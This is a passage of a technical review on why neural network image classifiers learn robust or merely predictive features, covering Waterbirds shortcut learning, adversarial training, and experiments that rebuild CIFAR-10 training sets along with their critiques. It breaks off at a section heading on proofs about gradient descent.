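# Robust and merely predictive features in neural networks: what training selects, and why

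## The question and its terms

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with the correct labels on a collection of examples. In most collections, more than one feature of an input predicts the label, and the labels alone don't determine which one the network will use. It might use a feature that people would also rely on and that still predicts the label when the input changes a little or comes from a new place, or it might use a pattern that happens to predict the label but easily stops doing so. Machine learning researchers study this question under several names, chiefly adversarial robustness, shortcut learning and simplicity bias.

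A standard example is a bird classifier that can rely on either the bird or the water behind it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which makes it possible to measure how much a classifier relies on the background. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), its images combine birds cut out of one photo collection with backgrounds from another, which show either water (ocean or lake) or forest. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training data, 95% of each class appears on its matching background. In the test data, each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

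Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, count 3,498 landbirds on land in the training set, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule that classifies each bird only by whether the background is water is therefore right on 4,555 of 4,795 training images, or 95%. The same rule is right on half of the test images.

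They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network that had already learned from other photographs, in the ordinary way. It scored 93.6% on the test images overall but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they removed the 240 mismatched images from the training set, so that bird and background always agreed, the overall score fell to 68.4% and the worst-group score to 33.4%. A network that used only the background would have scored 50% overall and 0% on the mismatched images, so this one was using the bird to some extent. But even if it got every matching image right, it was right on at most about 37% of the mismatched ones, so it usually followed the background when the two conflicted.

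Much larger models have trouble with these images too. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a general model for images and text, scored 70.6% on its worst group even though Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background. It had no training on this task, so some of its errors may come from uncertainty about which species count as waterbirds.

When several features predict the label, then, which does training select, and what tips the choice?

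### Features and how networks use them

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. Examples include the length of a bird's bill, the amount of blue in the lower half of a picture, and the strength of a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice. A network can use any of them as evidence for its answer.

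Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, which earlier work had often conflated. Predictivity is how often, or how strongly, a feature agrees with the correct label in a given dataset, and it depends only on the data. Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use the feature, so it also depends on the network. For example, water that fills most of a picture is probably more available than the shape of a bird's bill, regardless of how predictive either is.

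A trained network's reliance on a feature is the accuracy it loses when that feature is removed. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure reliance by giving each example a randomly drawn value of the feature, which breaks the feature's link to the label but leaves everything else unchanged. On a two-class problem, a drop to 50% accuracy means the network relied entirely on that feature, while no drop means it ignored the feature. A network can also encode a feature without relying on it much. On Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer found that retraining only the last layer, on data balanced across the four groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%, so the earlier layers must already have encoded a good deal about the bird.

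The intended feature is the one that the designers want the network to use and that still predicts the label when the setting changes. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but stops predicting it when the setting changes. The training data do not mark which features are intended and which are shortcuts. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people define the task.

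### Training and its biases

Standard training minimises average error on unaltered examples. If L(x, y; θ) is the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network with weights θ is on input x with label y, the aim is to make

E[L(x, y; θ)]

small, where E stands for the average over the data. Nothing in this expression concerns inputs that differ slightly from the data, and that is where adversarial examples come in. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually invisibly to people, so that the network misclassifies it. After a decade of work on the problem, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

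Adversarial training changes the objective. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write it as

E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)],

where the maximum runs over every perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ. In practice the procedure alternates: it searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training example, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed example. The set Δ usually contains all changes up to some size ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so that an attacker who spends more on one pixel has less for the others.

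Many settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias is everything besides the data that makes a learner prefer one of these settings over the others. It includes the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. The optimiser is the procedure, nearly always some form of gradient descent, that changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from the optimiser rather than from any term in the loss.

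Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions even when more complex ones fit the data as well or better. Testing for this bias requires a definition of "simple", and definitions vary. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, count the bits needed to describe the function.

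### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues give the distinction between robust and merely predictive features a formal shape. The label y is +1 or −1. They rescale every feature f to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that the choice of units makes no difference. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

In words, the feature tends to be positive when the label is positive and negative when it is negative. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the same holds after an attacker has done the worst that Δ allows to each input:

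E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

with the minimum over δ in Δ. (Strictly it is an infimum, since a smallest value need not exist.) A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps on ordinary data, and an attacker can turn it against the label.

Robustness in this sense depends on Δ, so a feature can be robust to perturbations of one size and non-robust to larger ones. The definition also covers some cases its authors did not intend. They acknowledge that adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can produce a single feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part is not worth learning. They argue that their experiments with rebuilt datasets rule out such cases in practice.

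### A worked example

In this example, features A and B have independent noise. Feature A equals the label, +1 or −1, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. Feature B equals 0.1 times the label plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.05. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Used alone, A gives the right answer with probability Φ(1/1) = 84.1% and B with probability Φ(0.1/0.05) = Φ(2) = 97.7%. B is more accurate because its signal is ten times smaller than A's but its noise is twenty times smaller.

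For two normal classes of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues give the most accurate rule as sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ), where μ holds the means and Σ the variances and covariances. With independent features each weight is simply the mean divided by the variance:

- weight on A: 1/1² = 1
- weight on B: 0.1/0.05² = 0.1/0.0025 = 40

The score A + 40B then has mean 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 in the direction of the correct label, and variance 1 + 40² × 0.0025 = 5. Its standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24, so accuracy is Φ(5/2.24) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7%.

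Suppose an attacker can move the point (A, B) by a total distance of 0.2. The most damaging move is along the weight vector and lowers the score by 0.2 × √(1² + 40²) ≈ 8.0. The mean score drops from 5 to −3, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3/2.24) = Φ(−1.34), about 9%. (If the attacker can move each feature by 0.2, the score drops by 0.2 × 41 = 8.2 and accuracy is 7.6%.) The rule that uses A alone loses a fifth of its mean, and its accuracy is Φ(0.8) = 78.8%.

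| Rule | Weights on A and B | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on clean data | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| B alone | 0 and 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| A alone | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Most accurate under attack | 1 and 0.58 | 85.5% | 79.6% |

After rescaling, feature A has a usefulness of 0.71 under the formal definitions, and this falls to 0.57 under attack. Feature B's usefulness is higher at first, 0.89, but falls to −0.89 under attack. B would count as robust against perturbations smaller than 0.1.

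The weight of 40 makes B's influence look larger than it is, because B varies over a small range. Once the features are rescaled, the ratio of the weights is roughly 1 to 3. But the attacker works in the original units, in which B is easy to change. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this mismatch between the distances that matter to the classifier and those that limit the attacker.

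In real images, the brittle signal can be spread across many features. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a case in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others each barely predict it. The average of the weak features predicts the label with over 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse that average by shifting each feature slightly. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. This trade-off is a property of the data, so no training method can avoid it.

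### Three meanings of "robust"

So far, "robust" has meant withstanding tiny perturbations. In other work it means withstanding a change of setting, such as from photographs of waterbirds mostly on water to photographs of them on land. It can also mean relying on the same cues that people use. A network may have any of these properties without the others.

A feature can survive small perturbations and still fail when the setting changes. If a network recognises waterbirds by the lake behind them, invisible changes to the pixels leave the water largely as it was, but the cue fails when the birds are on land. Adversarial training can even push a network towards such cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds, and found that they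 relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. Their analysis of a linear model suggests that this happens because an attacker with a fixed limit on the total ℓ2 size of the perturbation has to divide it among the features, so a model gains by spreading its weight over background features as well as the intended ones. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can perturb the extra features without perturbing the others less, and the effect appears only when the background features have the larger scale. However, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies conditions under which adversarial perturbations improve robustness to a change of setting.

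Surviving a change of setting doesn't make a feature robust to small perturbations, either. A faint plumage texture that went with a species on every continent would predict the species in any setting, but a small perturbation could still erase it.

Tsipras and colleagues expected adversarial training to bring networks closer to human vision, since people do not react to small perturbations either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers predicted individual choices at about chance, 48.6% to 51.3%, while the majority view of other participants predicted them about 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near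 50% because the two in a pair always give opposite answers, but one of the four could still have matched people's choices consistently, and none did. Seventeen other robust models offer a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, still clearly below the 81.3% agreement between participants.

A cue that humans use can also fail when the setting changes. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is a visible cue that works on most pictures, but it fails on polar bears.

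### Four answers

Ilyas and colleagues hold that a classifier trained for accuracy will use "any available signal", and that the loss distinguishes features only by how useful they are. On this view, networks are fragile because their training data contain useful but fragile features, much as in the worked example, though they allow that adversarial examples may have other sources. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly say that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using shortcuts.

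Others think that training favours features that are easy to learn, whether or not they are robust. Shah and colleagues report networks that rely wholly on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predict better, and Hermann and colleagues find that availability can override predictivity. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a network will probably make most use of the most available feature when features are equally predictive. How easy a feature must be may depend on the amount of data. Marty and colleagues argue that networks use a simple shortcut when examples are few, and switch to a more complex feature once its better predictions outweigh its complexity. This answer applies to changes of setting as well as small perturbations, while the other three mainly concern perturbations.

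A third answer is that the optimiser favours fragile solutions even where robust ones exist. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer and certain small datasets. The cause is a known implicit bias towards a large margin, where the margin is how far the network's output lies on the correct side of its decision threshold. In a linear model, a large margin relative to the size of the weights means that an attacker must change the input a lot to change the classification, but this does not hold in the networks they study. Slow training may add to the problem. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) describes a setting in which the implicit bias does favour the most robust boundary, but gradient descent does not reach it in any practical amount of time.

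The remaining answer is that fragility comes more from how networks store features than from the data. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many features at once so that the interference adds up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that a small model's vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, seriously consider whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, though they acknowledge that they could not manipulate it directly in a realistic network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,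 make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They also find that correlations in the data shape how the features overlap, so the data still matters in this explanation.

More than one of these answers could be true, and ordinary datasets do little to separate them, because predictivity, ease of learning and fragility all vary together. Experiments that vary these properties separately can help, since each answer implies a different result. If training selects predictive features regardless of whether they are robust, then removing the fragile ones from the data should be enough to make standard training produce a robust network. If ease of learning determines which features are selected, a network should favour the easier of two equally predictive features, and sometimes the easier one even when it predicts less well. If the optimiser causes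 the fragility, training should produce fragile networks even on data that a robust network could fit just as well. If the cause is how a network stores its features, vulnerability should change with the room it has for them, even when the useful signals in the data stay the same.

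## Experiments that rebuild the training set

If a network learns whatever features predict the label, then changing which features predict it should change what the network learns, even when the architecture and training procedure stay the same. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building new training sets from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, dogs and frogs. Restricted ImageNet groups larger photographs into nine classes of animals. They made four new sets from each collection, trained networks on them in the ordinary way, and tested the networks on the original test images with the true labels. In this section, "robust" means robust to small perturbations.

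### Removing fragile features from the images

The "robustified" set is meant to contain only features that a robust network uses. Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to determine what each image should contain. For CIFAR-10 the steps were these:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on the original images, against perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.5.
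2. Take a training image x with label y and record g(x), the activations in the last layer before the output. The network's answer is a linear function of these numbers, so they are the features it uses.
3. Draw another training image at random, without regard to y.
4. Change the pixels of this starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to make its activations as close as possible to g(x).
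5. Store the result with the label y.

Suppose x shows a frog and the starting image shows a dog. The finished image produces nearly the same activations in the robust network as the frog does, and it carries the label "frog". Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay as they were in the dog picture, and because the starting image was chosen at random, they no longer predict the label. This assumes that step 4 leaves those patterns unchanged, which is hard to check without a list of them.

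The control set is built with the same steps, but with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one. The finished images look much like the starting images, so most of them seem mislabelled to a person.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of ℓ2 size 0.25 | Attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
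| Standard, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the standard way on the robustified set classified 48.2% of test images correctly under the weaker attack, compared with 4.5% for one trained the same way on the original images. The control shows that the matching procedure does not make networks robust by itself. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the one that guided the reconstruction, so the images did not merely encode one network's weights.

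Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call the robustified set a counterexample to any claim that one part of the training setup, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, produces fragile networks regardless of the data. It does not contradict the proof by Vardi and colleagues, because that proof covers only certain datasets.

Training on the robustified set provides only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Ilyas and colleagues traced some of the shortfall to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. Under the weaker attack, a network trained on rebuilt images correctly classified 77.3% of its training images, 62.5% of rebuilt images it had not seen, and 48.3% of ordinary test images.

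Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, think the remaining robustness is too small to support the original conclusion. They repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger standard battery of attacks, and measured 18.9% accuracy at ℓ2 size 0.5. That is close to the 21.9% in the table, so the disagreement is mostly about whether classifying a fifth of the test images correctly under attack is enough to call a network robust. In their other tests, networks trained on the robustified set were less accurate. Without random flips and crops of the training images, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell to 8.2%. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, where 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale, it was 12.4% even with the flips and crops. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of fragility.

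*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the gap. In its replication, under attacks limited to 3/255 in ℓ∞ norm, the network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy, against 83.2% for adversarial training and 3.7% for standard training on the originals. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues then repeated the reconstruction, using the network trained on robustified images as the guide. If that network had relied on the same features as the robust network that guided the first reconstruction, the new images should have resembled the images whose features they were made to match. Instead they looked like the starting images, much as in the control set. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had gone back to using fragile features, which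 was possible because a robust network's features are partly built from fragile ones.

If they are right, step 4 did not completely remove the fragile features, and the experiment is a weaker test than it first seemed. It still shows that changing the data alone can make standard training produce a much more robust network, but not what standard training would do with data that had no fragile features. The gap is equally consistent with training using any predictive signal left in the images and with training favouring fragile signals when robust ones are also available.

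### Mislabelled images that teach the true classes

Ilyas and colleagues built the other two sets to test whether fragile features are enough on their own. For each training image, they chose a target class and searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classify the image as the target. They searched with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that lower the loss for the target class and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a limit, here an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. They stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label.

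In the random-label set, the target is equally likely to be any class, so an image's visible content is unrelated to its label. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images keep their true label by chance. In the fixed-rule set, each image gets the label of the next class on the list, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". The perturbations are nearly invisible, so a person would see ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

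| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later, reaching 55% after training on the random-label set and 44% after training on the fixed-rule set. They are therefore unlikely to have merely picked up quirks of one much-used test set.

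The Restricted ImageNet scores look better than they are because the classes are very unequal. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories behind the nine classes, so with equal numbers of test images per category, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Neither relabelled set directly trains a classifier to favour "dog", since one has its labels spread evenly and the most common label in the other is a different class, but the CIFAR-10 scores are still easier to interpret.

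The fixed-rule set is the stronger evidence, although it gives the lower scores. In the random-label set, the robust features are useless, so a network has little besides the fragile ones to learn from. But the robust features do predict the training label in the fixed-rule set. A network could learn to call anything that looks like a bird "cat", fit the training data, and then get nearly every test image wrong. To score above chance on the true labels, it has to learn enough from the fragile features to outweigh the misleading robust ones.

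Ilyas and colleagues confirmed the pull toward the shifted label by building a fixed-rule set with a robust network in place of the ordinary one. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so they add little that predicts the shifted label. A network trained on these images gave the shifted label on 65.5% of test images and the true label on 5.8%, compared with 16.2% and 43.7% when the perturbations came from the ordinary network.

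### How a wrong label can teach the right answer

In the worked example from the previous section, the most accurate rule gives a weight of 1 to the robust feature A (the label plus noise of 1) and a weight of 40 to the fragile feature B (0.1 times the label plus noise of 0.05).

With two classes, the fixed rule swaps the labels. An attack of ℓ2 size 0.2 towards the new label changes B by almost the full 0.2 and A by only 0.005, because the classifier is most sensitive to B. B's average was 0.1 in the direction of the old label, so it starts at −0.1 in the direction of the new one, and the attack raises it to +0.1. A's average stays at about −1 in the direction of the new label. In the relabelled data, B therefore has the same relation to the new label as it originally had to the true label, while A has the opposite relation.

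The most accurate rule for the relabelled data then has these weights:

- weight on A: −1/1² = −1
- weight on B: 0.1/0.05² = 40

On the original data, with true labels, the score −A + 40B has mean −1 + 4 = 3 and standard deviation √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, so its accuracy is Φ(3/2.24) = Φ(1.34), about 91%. The rule gets most examples right despite giving A the wrong sign, because it gives B the correct one.

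The outcome would be different if the original classifier had also relied on a feature C that was pure noise. An attack could push C towards the new label, and a second classifier would learn to use it, but C would not help on the original data. Engstrom and colleagues base their interpretation on this contrast. If adversarial perturbations exploited only meaningless sensitivities, a network trained on the perturbed images would do badly on ordinary ones.

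Results for normally distributed data do not always carry over to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier on such data can reach perfect test accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong adversary, even when the attack leaves the training data almost entirely mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. The two-feature example therefore explains how learning from perturbations is possible, but the evidence that it happens with photographs has to come from the experiments.

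### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

The experiments have held up well to replication. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces six invited comments in the journal *Distill* and reports no failed attempt to reproduce the results. Two of the commenters were sceptical at first and rebuilt relabelled sets themselves. The disagreements are about what the results mean.

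The perturbations may contain faint traces of robust features. For example, a perturbation towards "frog" might make an image slightly greener. That change is too small for anyone to notice, but nothing else visible predicts the label in the random-label set, so a network might learn from it that green goes with frogs. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a new linear classifier on the relabelled sets, using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness one can verify exactly.

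On the random-label set, this gave 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. Guessing gives 10%, so some robust information had leaked. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%, and the leak is a larger share of that. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound on the leak, since a deeper robust network might extract more. Another result from Ilyas and colleagues also suggests a leak. They made a random-label set with a robust network, whose perturbations should contain few useful fragile features, and a new network trained on that set still reached 25.2%.

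On the fixed-rule set, the same ten features gave 6.8% accuracy, which is below chance. This would be expected if the robust features point to the wrong class and the perturbations are too weak to reverse them. Goh concludes that fragile features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule accuracy. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that the random-label set leaks robust features and say this was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-rule set. The 63.3% therefore overestimates the accuracy that fragile features can produce alone, but the leak does not undermine the 43.7%.

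### Transfer between networks, and perturbations that teach nothing

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture or different training data. This would be explained by the networks relying on the same fragile features. If two networks have learned the same faint pattern as evidence for "cat", adding that pattern to a picture will mislead both.

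To test the explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set they had made with a ResNet-50. Some architectures learned more from this set than others, as measured on ordinary test images. When trained normally, those same architectures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, and shared features are only one possible cause. Networks that store correlated features in similarly overlapping ways could also share weaknesses, as the superposition account implies.

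Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. The method attacks one network and uses ten others with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack moves the image towards the target class according to the first network and towards the true class according to the other ten. The resulting image fools only the first network.

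These attacks fooled the target network about 99% of the time. Under an ℓ2 limit, they fooled a newly trained network in 1.7% of cases, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the figures were 0.8% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran built a fixed-rule set from these non-transferring perturbations, networks trained on it no longer learned the true classes. With the ℓ∞ version, a new network gave the true label on 2.5% of test images and the shifted label on 75.9%, because it had learned from the visible content of the training images.

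Some adversarial examples contain nothing that helps on ordinary images. Nakkiran calls these bugs, and also built a task in which a network becomes fragile even though the data has no fragile direction. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Black and white pixels differ by 2, and a linear classifier can solve the task even when every pixel is changed by up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, but fitting the wrong labels forced its output to vary sharply between neighbouring images.

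Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out bugs. They claim that useful fragile features exist and cause some adversarial examples, so fixing every bug would not eliminate adversarial examples. In their view, Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and shared features, because networks did not learn useful features from perturbations chosen not to transfer. They also point out that the network in the experiment with black and white images stays robust if no labels are wrong, so the data matters there too.

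Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average prediction. They scaled this change so that 0 means no change and 1 means the typical difference in predictions between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked network.

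The mix depends heavily on the size of the attack. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 51.4% of successful attacks scored below 0.05 when the ℓ∞ limit was 1/255, compared with 32.3% at 3/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. The exact shares depend on the cut-off, since there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but the trend is the same at every cut-off tested. It seems that the smallest perturbations that work are often bugs, and that attacks with a larger limit mostly change features that other networks use too.

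Two further results suggest that the distinction is not just a matter of definition. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time after the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Non-transferring examples made by Nakkiran's method kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the true label in 85.7% of cases. A change to training can also reduce one weakness and leave the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights shift slightly, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the copies' shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

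The measure's weak point is its assumption that whatever several copies share comes from the data. The copies also share an architecture and a training procedure, and either could give them the same flaw. Crawford and colleagues' replication provides some support for the assumption. Networks trained on the random-label and fixed-rule sets reached 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while those trained on versions made from non-transferring perturbations reached only 11.3% and 7.8%.

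### Networks that learn without labels

All the networks so far learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues asked whether fragile features are useful to other kinds of learner, on the grounds that a real feature of the images should help with more than one task. They tried three methods that learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image.
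- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise.

They trained each kind of network on robustified images and on images made like the control set, which contain the fragile features. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's activations and tested it on ordinary images. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods, including supervised learning, was 0.791 with robustified images and 0.307 with fragile features. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, although supervised learning reached 0.645 with fragile features.

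Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture that had learned in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and are not truly useful.

The experiments support the first half of this better than the second. Training without labels does not reward a network for encoding a faint pattern just because the pattern correlates with a class name. In images made like the control set, nearly everything visible comes from a random starting picture, so a method that models the visible content will mostly encode that picture. Poor accuracy then means that the method did not pick up the pattern. The pattern could still predict the class in ordinary photographs, which is all that "useful" means in Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

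The reverse experiment also suggests that each method finds fragile features of its own. Li and colleagues started from random noise and made images containing a contrastive network's fragile features. Another contrastive network trained on these images reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a supervised network reached 18.7%. The separation is not complete, however, because a simplified attack that only pushed an image's activations away from their original values lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 33.2%. Attacks on the full contrastive objective lowered it only to 70.3%.

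This limits the original result about what training selects. The training objective helps determine which fragile features a network acquires, so "whatever predicts" has to mean whatever predicts the network's training target.

### Preference, and the network behind the perturbations

The fixed-rule experiment shows that predictive fragile features, as defined, exist, that they are enough for accuracy well above chance, and that standard training uses them even when robust features are available. Engstrom and colleagues make the stronger claim that networks can rely more on fragile features than on robust ones, because their fixed-rule network matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2% of the time.

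That comparison changes with the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary perturbations under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the result reversed, with 23.7% for the true labels and 40.4% for the shifted ones. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, the true labels were ahead, 33.2% to 27.3%. These results would be hard to reconcile if they measured a preference of the network.

The two-feature example shows why these experiments need not measure a preference for fragile or robust features. An attack of size 0.2 produced a rule that follows B and is right on 91% of the original data. With an attack of size 0.12, B's average in the direction of the new label is only 0.02, its weight falls from 40 to 8, and the rule is right on about 43% of the original data, so it follows A more than B. The rule switches between following mostly A and mostly B at an attack size of 0.125. In each case the rule is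 the most accurate one for its training data, with no preference for either kind of feature. The experimenter sets the strength of the fragile signal by choosing the attack, and leaves the robust signal at full strength. A test of preference would have to control how predictive both signals are.

It is also unclear how far the features belong to the images, because a trained network made every perturbation. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn useful features from wrongly labeled images without any perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with the wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels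 to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained on the clothing pictures with those labels recognised 91.0% of handwritten digits.

Wallace describes these results as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The first network was trained on the true labels, and its mistakes contain information about how it classifies inputs. On this view, training on the fixed-rule set works because the perturbations carry information about the network that made them.

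Engstrom and colleagues answer that they were already proposing distillation of features. A second network can learn a useful classifier from the first one's perturbations only if those perturbations involve features that are useful on ordinary images. The group also cites Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, whose labels match the first network's answers just as well. A network trained on those examples learns nothing about the true classes, so agreement with the first network cannot be sufficient for the second to learn them.

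This answer seems right that the features are useful, since they predict the labels of photographs that neither network saw in training. Copying could not achieve that if the first network had learned only noise. The answer gives less support to the claim that the features are in the data independently of any network. Nakkiran objects that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile function that matches it on all the data and differs only at nearby points. Which of these functions count as features then depends on which ones a given kind of network can learn. Crawford and colleagues conclude something similar from their robustified images, arguing that features are defined by how a network processes its input as well as by the task.

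Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that fragility comes purely from the dataset, and they grant that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features responsible. To separate the data's contribution from the network's, an experimenter would need to specify the features in advance, without using a trained network to find them.

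## Proofs about gradient descent and small perturbations

A proof starts from data that a formula describes completely, so it can specify the features in advance. Before any training, we can work out which features predict the label, how large a perturbation each one can withstand, and whether a network could be both accurate and robust. In this section, "robust" means robust to small perturbations, mostly of limited ℓ2 size.

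### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

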